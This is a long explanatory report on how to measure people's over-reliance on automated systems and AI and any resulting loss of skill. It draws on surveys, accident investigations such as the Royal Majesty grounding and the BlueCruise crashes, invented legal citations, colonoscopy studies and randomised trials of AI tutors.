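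The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Over the same period, the share who said they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90% to 73%, and the share who said they could check the answers fell from 86% to 68%. These changes alone don't establish that using AI weakened their skills, or even their confidence.

The fall from 90% to 73% represents 18 of 20 people and then 16 of 22. If nothing had changed, two separate samples of these sizes would still differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and call the results exploratory.

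The mix of respondents also changed, with students making up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third. If 95% of staff and 60% of students thought they could solve difficult problems alone, and none of them changed their minds, the new mix alone would lower the overall figure from 80% to 74%. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for people who answered every time. They can also check whether those who dropped out had given different answers at the start, because people who lose interest in AI may also stop answering surveys about it.

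Hümmer and colleagues also set four mathematical problems in each wave, from finding 20% of 150 to maximising a profit under constraints. Overall accuracy changed little across the three waves (75.0%, 76.1% and 72.3%). This doesn't show that people kept their skills, because they could use ChatGPT on the problems, and those who took part more than once had seen them before. The gap between scores on the easiest and hardest problems was about as wide in the first wave (100% and 50%) as in the third (95% and 48%), so it doesn't show a decline over time.

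The problems were more useful for checking what people believed. In the third wave, 94% of those who gave an opinion thought their solution to the hardest problem was correct, but only 11 of the 23 solutions were, a gap of 46 percentage points. The gap is given as 81 points in one table of the paper, because the share of correct solutions is listed there as 13.0% instead of 47.8%. With either figure, these participants' own assessments would have been a poor substitute for marking their answers.

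### When worry becomes loss

Surveys of health workers have produced some of the most quoted figures on AI and skills. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients from online panels in the United States for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), over four days in March 2026. When asked "How concerned are you about deskilling?", 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses expressed concern. With samples of this size, the difference between the two professions could be due to chance.

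Of the patients, 68% said the same, although they have no clinical skills to lose. The question evidently measures a general worry about medicine, and a doctor could answer yes while thinking only of younger colleagues. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference tools, so it has a commercial interest in how clinicians view the risks of AI, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

The meaning of these figures shifted as others repeated them. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026 that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing their own skills. An article in ThePrint stated that growing reliance "is eroding their ability" to do their work, then cited the same percentages. Both articles also described studies that measured performance, and those studies may support a claim that skills are being lost. The survey can't add to that support,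 because people can fear a loss that never happens or fail to notice a real one.

The cut-off for counting someone as concerned can also change the reported percentage. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. According to EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, 88% were at least mildly concerned about skill loss from AI, while 70% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about the skills of students and doctors in training. The 70% figure excludes mild concern and is only about trainees. Neither figure is comparable with the 77% from the other survey unless the questions and cut-offs match.

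### When a survey is the right tool

Asking people is the best way to find out what they think or know. A hospital that wants to know whether nurses will accept a new tool needs their opinion of it. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, only 27% of clinicians said their organisation had a published policy on using generative AI, and another 29% didn't know whether it had one. Some of the organisations in that second group may well have had a policy, but it couldn't guide the work of clinicians who didn't know about it.

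Surveys can also reveal reasons that a record of behaviour would miss. Among Lee and colleagues' 319 workers, 83 mentioned trust in the AI or reliance on it as a reason for not thinking critically, 58 had difficulty judging its answers, 55 considered the task trivial and 44 lacked time. A sales worker with a daily quota said there was little time to think about the results. A marketing writer left the checking to another part of the team. All of these people might look equally careless in a computer log, but a warning about AI errors would do little for the sales worker, and the marketing writer may not need one.

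When researchers can observe only a little behaviour, a survey can help them decide where to look. If people in one department report far less checking than people in the others, researchers have reason to test that department first, though this doesn't prove that it misses more errors. Questions about a recent occasion are probably more useful than questions about habits. An employer could ask employees which figures they checked in the last report an AI wrote for them, then look for errors left in those figures in a few of the reports.

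## Judging over-reliance from accidents and working records

Unlike a survey or a laboratory test, an accident shows what people did in real work with no researcher watching. But the investigator starts out knowing that the machine was wrong and that nobody stepped in, and has to work out why. Over-reliance is only one possible reason. The person may have been drunk, ill or busy, or had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

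To judge whether a person relied too much on an automated system, an investigator has to establish what the system displayed, what other information the person could have used, and how often the person compared the two. The investigator also has to ask whether the job and the equipment gave the person a fair chance to compare them.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston when it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty on Rose and Crown Shoal* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to a loose cable.

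The cable came away from the antenna of the ship's satellite navigation (GPS) receiver about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 33 hours while the wind and sea pushed the ship westward.

The receiver chirped for one second when it lost the satellites, and from then on its screen showed "DR" (for "dead reckoning", as this kind of estimate is called) and "SOL" in small letters. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. An electronic map on the console showed the ship on its planned course throughout.

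The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. They also had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's estimate. After the cable failed, both positions were estimates based on the same speed and compass data, so the alarm did not sound.

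A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position when the crew looked at it after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. The ship was many miles off course by then, so his account is hard to believe, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, the harbour setting. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned the officers as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

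### Avoiding hindsight

After a ship runs aground, everything unusual that happened beforehand looks like a warning. An investigator can reduce this hindsight bias by asking whether each event might well have happened even if the ship had been on course.

| Time | Event | Likely if the ship had been on course? |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | Radar shows an object where the chief officer expects the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes | Yes |
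| After 20:30 | Lookouts report high red lights to the left | No, the radio towers on Nantucket are normally too far away to see |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radios a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where the officer on watch believes he is | Yes, the call could be for another ship |
| By 21:45 | The second buoy has not appeared | Unlikely, the officer had seen the buoys on earlier trips |
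| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | No, the chart shows no shallow water in the lanes |

The object on the radar was probably a different buoy, but it appeared at the expected time and place. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from confirming by eye which buoy it was. The NTSB also considered it reasonable that the second officer, who was on watch later that evening, did not answer the fishing boat. The call gave a distant position, didn't sound urgent and was mixed with conversation in Portuguese.

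The missing buoy, the red lights and the pale water are better evidence against the second officer, because he could have recognised them as odd at the time. When the captain asked whether he had seen the second buoy, the officer said yes. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He used the GPS reading in place of a sighting that should have served as a check on the GPS.

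It also helps to look at how the same officers behaved on earlier voyages, when there was no accident. The GPS signal had often failed for a few minutes. The alarm usually sounded, the map jumped about, and the officers switched the autopilot to a different mode. So they generally responded to GPS faults, but they had come to depend on the alarm to alert them, and this time it couldn't. The NTSB thought that three and a half years of reliable service might have convinced them that they no longer needed a second source of position.

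### Operator or design

An investigator can also blame the operator for a fault in the design. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver marked its positions as invalid after the cable failed, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed it to read that mark, and it could not compare GPS with Loran-C. The receiver had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not used it. The cruise line had not bought the manufacturer's training, so the second officer learned the system on the job.

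The NTSB named over-reliance in its statement of probable cause, alongside poor training, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. It concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly suited to its users. Three officers and the captain all missed the fault, which suggests that replacing any one of them might not have prevented the grounding.

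Whether the officers were complacent depends on the standard used to judge them. The cruise line told them to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not say how or require them to compare GPS with Loran-C. The NTSB judged them by the older rule of seamanship that a navigator should never rely on a single source. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, asked it to add that rule to its procedures.

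### A hands-free car and a stopped one

Ford's BlueCruise steers a car and controls its speed on certain highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers two crashes in which drivers were using BlueCruise. In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at 75 mph hit a car stopped in the middle lane, killing the driver of the stopped car. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automatic systems braked.

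Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control did not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford had designed it that way because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and trigger sudden braking in traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. But the road was straight and lit, and the stopped car was in plain view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A driver ahead had seen it and changed lanes.

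A camera recorded where the Ford's driver looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Seconds, in order |
|---|---|
| Navigation screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Navigation screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Navigation screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total. The car had warned him to watch the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, and he may have believed it, since he did glance at the road repeatedly. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people shown brief glimpses of road scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

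The recording is good evidence that the driver was distracted. To call it over-reliance, an investigator also has to show that he looked away because he was leaving the driving to the car. The NTSB inferred this from his glances, the warnings and his familiarity with the system. The inference is plausible, but people also stare at navigation screens while steering themselves. The best comparison would be his glances with BlueCruise off, but the car saved gaze data only when it was on. The NTSB instead cites studies of other drivers, who were more likely to do something else, and looked away for longer, when using partial automation than when driving by hand. These studies support the inference but can't prove that this driver was over-relying on the system.

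The second crash killed two people in Philadelphia eight days later. The Ford's driver was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, was probably using a phone, and had an estimated blood alcohol level about twice the legal limit. The NTSB again included over-reliance among the causes, but nobody can say how much it contributed, which makes this crash harder to interpret than the first. Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Alcohol doesn't explain the San Antonio crash, where police found no sign that the Ford's driver was drunk.

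Ford's driver-monitoring system also had design faults. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds without a break, and a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds restarted the count. It therefore classed the San Antonio driver as attentive during the last five seconds before the crash. Europe's car safety rating programme, Euro NCAP, calls for a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and requires a two-second look at the road to restart the count. Under that rule, the driver should have received a further warning, though two earlier warnings had not kept his eyes on the road.

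The NTSB asked Ford to change the monitoring system. But its statement of probable cause for the San Antonio crash mentions the driver's over-reliance and the car's failure to detect the stopped vehicle, and leaves out the weak monitoring. Someone who read only that statement would judge the driver more harshly than the full investigation supports.

### Invented court cases

Lawyers and others who use language models to write court filings sometimes cite cases the model made up. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by a French lawyer, lists court decisions about such material. In most, the court found or implied that someone had relied on it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, some 90% written that year. Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, reported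 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

Each invented case in a court filing is direct evidence of a commission error. Anyone who had looked up the citation would have failed to find the decision, so the person who filed it almost certainly did not check. Investigators rarely have such clear evidence of whether an operator glanced at a display or missed an alarm.

It is less clear why people don't check. In October 2025, a federal court in Colorado warned someone who was suing United Airlines without a lawyer and had cited five invented cases. A person without legal training may not know that models invent cases, or where to look one up. Lawyers have less excuse, and Pfefferkorn, of Stanford University, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study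 in which specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents still produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%. A lawyer who chose such a tool to avoid invented cases may have been misled about how much checking it needed.

The database can't show whether people are becoming more careless. Charlotin doesn't track all uses of AI in court filings, so nobody can calculate the share that contain invented cases. A filing enters the list only if someone notices the problem and a court writes about it. The count may have tripled because more people use AI, because they check less, because judges look harder, or because Charlotin has found older decisions.

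### Counting failures without successes

Suppose investigators record every accident they attribute to over-reliance on a driving system, and each one happens because a driver misses a system failure. As the system becomes more reliable, more people use it.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 2 million | 10 million |
| System failures that a driver must catch | 800 | 1,000 |
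| Accidents attributed to over-reliance | 20 | 50 |
| Accidents per million hours | 10 | 5 |
| Share of failures that drivers miss | 2.5% | 5% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that accidents from over-reliance had more than doubled, while the manufacturer reported, also correctly, that the accident rate had halved. Neither figure would show that drivers had also become twice as likely to miss a failure. To judge whether drivers are monitoring less well, an investigator needs to know how many failures they caught, but people rarely report those.

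Real crash counts are also hard to compare because some companies learn of far more crashes than others. US carmakers must report serious crashes in which partial automation was in use. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. These counts don't show how much more dangerous one system is than the other, because Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data that its cars sent automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an internet forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. In 2017, the NTSB asked the US road safety regulator to make companies report how many miles people drive with such systems on. It closed that request in 2026, recording the regulator's response as unacceptable.

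Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing similar cars with and without the technology. The NTSB describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than cars that had only features such as collision warnings and automatic braking. The comparison includes uneventful driving as well as crashes, but it also includes driving with the system off, so it can't isolate what happens when drivers rely on the system.

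### What working records can add

Many systems keep records during ordinary work, covering successes as well as failures. On the *Royal Majesty*, an automatic logger recorded the course and speed it received from the GPS. From about an hour after departure, it recorded the course as either 197° or 0°, while the ship was heading 336°. Investigators used this log to work out when the cable had failed. Anyone reading it during the voyage could have seen that something was wrong.

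In an office, software may record how often people accept or override a system's suggestions. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show over-reliance, because people should accept most suggestions from an accurate system. Suppose a program processes 1,000 invoices and gets 30 wrong. Two clerks each check all the invoices and override 30, so both have an acceptance rate of 97%. The first clerk overrides the 30 wrong entries. The second overrides one wrong entry and 29 correct ones, so 29 errors get through and 29 correct entries are spoiled.

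An employer can tell the two clerks apart by having someone independently recheck a random sample of what each accepted. In a sample of 100, the first clerk would have no errors and the second about three, with about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rechecking the overrides as well would show how often each clerk rejected a correct entry.

A short review time can show that someone did not have time to check a document fully. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word legal brief takes 20 minutes to read. Someone who approves it two minutes after first opening it has not read all of it, unless they had seen a draft before. A long review time is much weaker evidence that someone did check the document, because it may have been open while they did something else.

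Records of attention can mislead in the same way. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice told the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time. Those response times alone would have suggested that he was supervising the car carefully. In Philadelphia, the camera system recorded the driver as looking ahead for the whole five seconds before the crash. Investigators later tested the same model of car with a person holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

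A record is more useful if researchers have shown that it predicts errors. The NTSB cites research linking more activity unrelated to driving with a higher risk of crashing, and the field studies in which drivers did more of this activity when using partial automation. These findings suggest that records of such activity can reveal a real danger. They don't show how much of the danger the automation causes, because drivers may also turn their attention elsewhere when they judge the road to be less risky.

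An organisation could look for a similar link in its own records by checking whether the work people approve fastest contains the most errors. It would have to compare items of similar difficulty, because people approve easy items quickly and those items contain few errors, which could make careless checking look safe.

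## Testing skill after the machine is taken away

Records of ordinary work rarely show how well people would do without a system. To measure dependence, a researcher has to take the system away and have people do the work themselves. This removal test can also show whether people have lost skill, although a low score has several other possible causes.

### Building the test

In a full removal test, everyone first does the task alone to set a baseline. Some people then use the system for a time while a comparison group continues without it, preferably with people assigned to the groups at random. Finally, everyone does the task alone again.

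Suppose a company tests 200 programmers on finding bugs, gives half of them an AI assistant for six months, and then tests everyone again without it. Their average scores out of 100 are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 60 | 58 |
| Worked without it | 60 | 66 |

The programmers who used the assistant end up 8 points behind the comparison group. They lost 2 points of skill they once had, which is deskilling, and missed 6 points they would have gained by doing the work themselves. Without the baseline, the company would have only the final scores of 58 and 66 and might conclude that the assistant had destroyed a good deal of skill. It might conclude that almost nothing had happened if it had no comparison group and saw only the drop from 60 to 58.

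The 8-point gap is more trustworthy than its division into lost skill and missed learning. If the second test was 3 points harder than the first, the assistant's users really gained 1 point of skill and the others gained 9, so the whole gap is missed learning. The company can guard against a difference in difficulty by giving half of each group one version of the test first and the other half the other version.

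People can also become more dependent without losing any skill. A doctor who finds 70 of 100 tumours alone and 80 with a tool would find 10 fewer if the tool disappeared. If a better version raises the aided figure to 90, the doctor would find 20 fewer without it, despite still finding 70 alone. Only a fall in unaided performance suggests deskilling, and the researcher still has to rule out two other explanations for it.

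People may do worse after the machine is taken away even if they have not lost any skill. Those who have just had help may find the task tedious without it and stop trying. Paying for right answers and recording how often people give up can help to reveal this. The cases may also have changed, since a doctor will find fewer tumours if fewer patients have them. Researchers can give everyone the same cases in a laboratory, but a hospital has to take the patients who come.

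The unaided test should also resemble the aided work in everything except the help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap couldn't be attributed to AI.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

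In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer if they are not removed. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

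Before the AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) = 0.023, or 2.3 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a fall this large.

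The deskilling result comes from comparing one season with the next. *Augmentation or erosion?* rightly calls this a non-randomised comparison. The study is easy to mistake for a randomised trial because the centres were taking part in one. That trial assigned examinations to AI or no AI according to the date, so it can show how much the AI helps.

Differences between the earlier and later patients may explain some of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for such differences, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting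 an adenoma (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

On days with AI, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the difference may be due to chance.

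The doctors may also have hurried, because they were doing nearly twice as many examinations. The study had no data on how long they spent looking.

The fall was also very uneven. Rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at the two centres where they had started highest, and by 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. As Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, an unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to drop back whatever happens next.

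Even if the doctors did search less well, they may not have lost any ability. They knew whether the AI was on, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may have become less motivated and focused without it. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a hospital would need to know the cause, because more training would do little for a doctor who can find adenomas but isn't looking hard enough.

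Two related measures in the study did not significantly decline, but this is weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than the critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) suggest. The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about 20%, almost exactly in proportion to the main result. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, but the doctors found only about 90 in the whole study, so even a fall of a third could have gone unnoticed.

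In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the result as "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors get less practice at what a tool does well and focus on other parts of the job. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that trials should now test whether the effect was real.

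### Colonoscopy in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across. These growths are easier to record than adenomas because they don't need laboratory analysis.

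| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors and patients, the less experienced doctors' detection rate was almost the same after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. Without that adjustment, they appear to have kept more than half their gain, mostly because the three doctors with the lowest detection rates did 44% of the group's examinations before the AI and only 12% after it, which raised the average.

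The experienced doctors showed no clear loss either. Their result is consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the loss could be nearly as large as the one in Poland. They also did no better with the AI than without it. If they paid it little attention, using it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could explain why the two studies' results differ. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may search less carefully while they are used to seeing marks on the screen, then recover once the marks are permanently removed. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. This matters especially for the less experienced Norwegian doctors, whose examinations spanned about two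 years. Without AI, they might have improved over that time, and an unchanged result would not reveal that missed learning.

### What airline pilots forget

Pilots raised the same worry long before doctors did. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator through routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation, and graded their flying. According to Werfelman (2015), the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They did worse at the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

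Casner and colleagues concluded that how well pilots retain these thinking skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. A pilot who works out where the aircraft should be and compares that with the map gets some practice on every flight, while one who only watches the map gets none. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and others in which pilots' cognitive skills deteriorated significantly after four months without flying.

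The simulator study compared skills with one another and had no record of how well the same 16 pilots had flown before they grew used to automation, so some of them may never have been good at navigating without a map. The finding that manual control survives is also disputed. In their reply to the letters about colonoscopy, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

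### Learning with a chatbot

Experienced doctors and pilots have skills to lose. Students and beginners are still acquiring theirs, and most of the randomised evidence is about them.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and students solved practice problems and then took a closed-book exam on similar ones. During practice, some classes had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had a guided tutor based on the same model, and the rest had only their notes and textbooks. The guided tutor gave hints instead of answers, and its instructions included the correct solutions and common mistakes.

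| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by nearly half but lowered exam scores by 5.4 points, or 17% (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10 points). The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores, and students who used it then did about as well in the exam as students who had only books. The estimate for the guided tutor is precise enough to make a loss of more than about three points unlikely.

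There is weak evidence that the chatbot harmed students by teaching them mistakes. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Students did not do clearly worse on exam problems when the chatbot tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem, though its arithmetic errors had a borderline link with worse results. Students' most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?", which suggests that many were copying. The guided tutor both withheld answers and made fewer errors, so the experiment can't show how much each change helped.

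Asking students how they had done would have given the wrong answer for both groups. Those who had the ordinary chatbot did not believe they had learned less, although they had, and those who had the guided tutor believed they had done better in the exam than they had.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 mostly junior software engineers. The engineers wrote programs using Trio, a code library new to them, and were randomly assigned to have access to an AI assistant or not. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group scored an average of 50%, compared with 67% for the group without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, so on average they understood less with little or no gain in speed. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, an AI company with no commercial interest in such a result.

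This loss was much larger than the one in Turkey, although both are sometimes described as 17%. The students in Turkey scored 5.4 points lower than their comparison group, which is 17% of that group's score. The engineers scored 17 points lower than theirs, which is a quarter of that group's score. In standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary, the loss was about 0.2 for the students and 0.74 for the engineers. The engineers' study had only 52 people, so their true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points.

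How people used the AI may matter as much as whether they had it. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, the four engineers who delegated most heavily averaged below 40% on the quiz, while five who asked follow-up questions and requested explanations averaged above 65%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

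None of the engineers knew Trio beforehand, so the trial could not measure the loss of existing skill. It shows that people can complete a task with AI and understand it less than if they had done it alone. Engineers who already know a library may be affected differently.

### Losing skill or giving up

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure effort as well as ability. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some participants could use an AI assistant that already had the answers. They then lost access to it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and were paid the same however many they solved.

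| | Solved without AI: earlier AI users / others | Skipped without AI: earlier AI users / others |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Second experiment, fractions | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Third experiment, reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by copying. The rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more people who were bad at fractions in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead used a short test that everyone took before the AI was introduced. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to about 6, and the difference in skipping could then be due to chance.

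Skipping explains only part of the gap. In the second experiment, people who had used AI earlier solved about 79% of the problems they tried, and the others solved about 83%. Practice may explain the rest of the difference, because one of the three final fraction problems was identical to an earlier one, which people without AI had already worked through themselves.

In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who said they had not used it. All three groups had done about equally well on the first short test. That makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were worse at fractions, but they may have cared less about the task from the start.

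Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, ran something close to a full removal test. They measured how fast 124 people placed objects correctly in logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could get AI help for a small penalty. They also paid participants for correct solutions in the final test to give them a reason to keep trying.

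All three groups got faster between the first and last tests. People who never had AI improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. The cheap-help group's smaller gain could be due to chance. On the last test, that group was as accurate as the others but took longer, at 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for people without AI. If the help did any harm, it slowed learning, since even the people with cheap help finished well above where they began. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more time on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no clear difference once they accounted for that time.

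### When people keep what they gain

Using AI can also leave people better at working alone. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during online chats, and workers with access to it resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. When it broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they got it.

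The outages were an unplanned removal test, so workers could not prepare for it. Workers were also gaining ordinary experience over the same months, but the researchers could account for this by comparing them with colleagues who got the assistant later. However, the outages were short, and the length of a chat is a poor measure of whether a worker could solve an unfamiliar problem. The job may also be well suited to learning from AI, because the same questions recur and workers see a suggested reply each time and decide whether to send it.

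Whether AI seems to help learning can also depend on the comparison group, because AI can easily be better than no help but still worse than ordinary study. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT gained 17% between tests, while those who got no help gained 1.85%. The comparison students in Bastani and colleagues' study, however, had notes, textbooks and a lesson from their teacher.

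Three randomised trials of AI tutors published in 2026 lasted longer than a single session, and their results conflict. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and is more than students there typically gain in a year. Stronger students benefited most.

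At a US university, a different Liu and colleagues found the opposite in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*. They compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to an AI tutor, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. In the third trial, *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low gave students in 18 Tennessee middle schools the Khan Academy learning website with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small, similar to those from the website without the tutor.

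The trials differ in country, age, subject and tutor, so nobody can say which difference matters. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, which may have kept students from just collecting answers. The trials also measured different outcomes. A final grade often includes coursework that students may have done with help, so it measures unaided skill less directly than a supervised test does.

### Did earlier tools do any harm?

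Margondai and colleagues set out the case that earlier tools did little harm, though people had similar worries about them. Hardly anyone now thinks that literacy has made people less intelligent, although Plato condemned writing because he thought people would stop using their memories. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that students who used calculators became better at calculation and problem-solving. A third, of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

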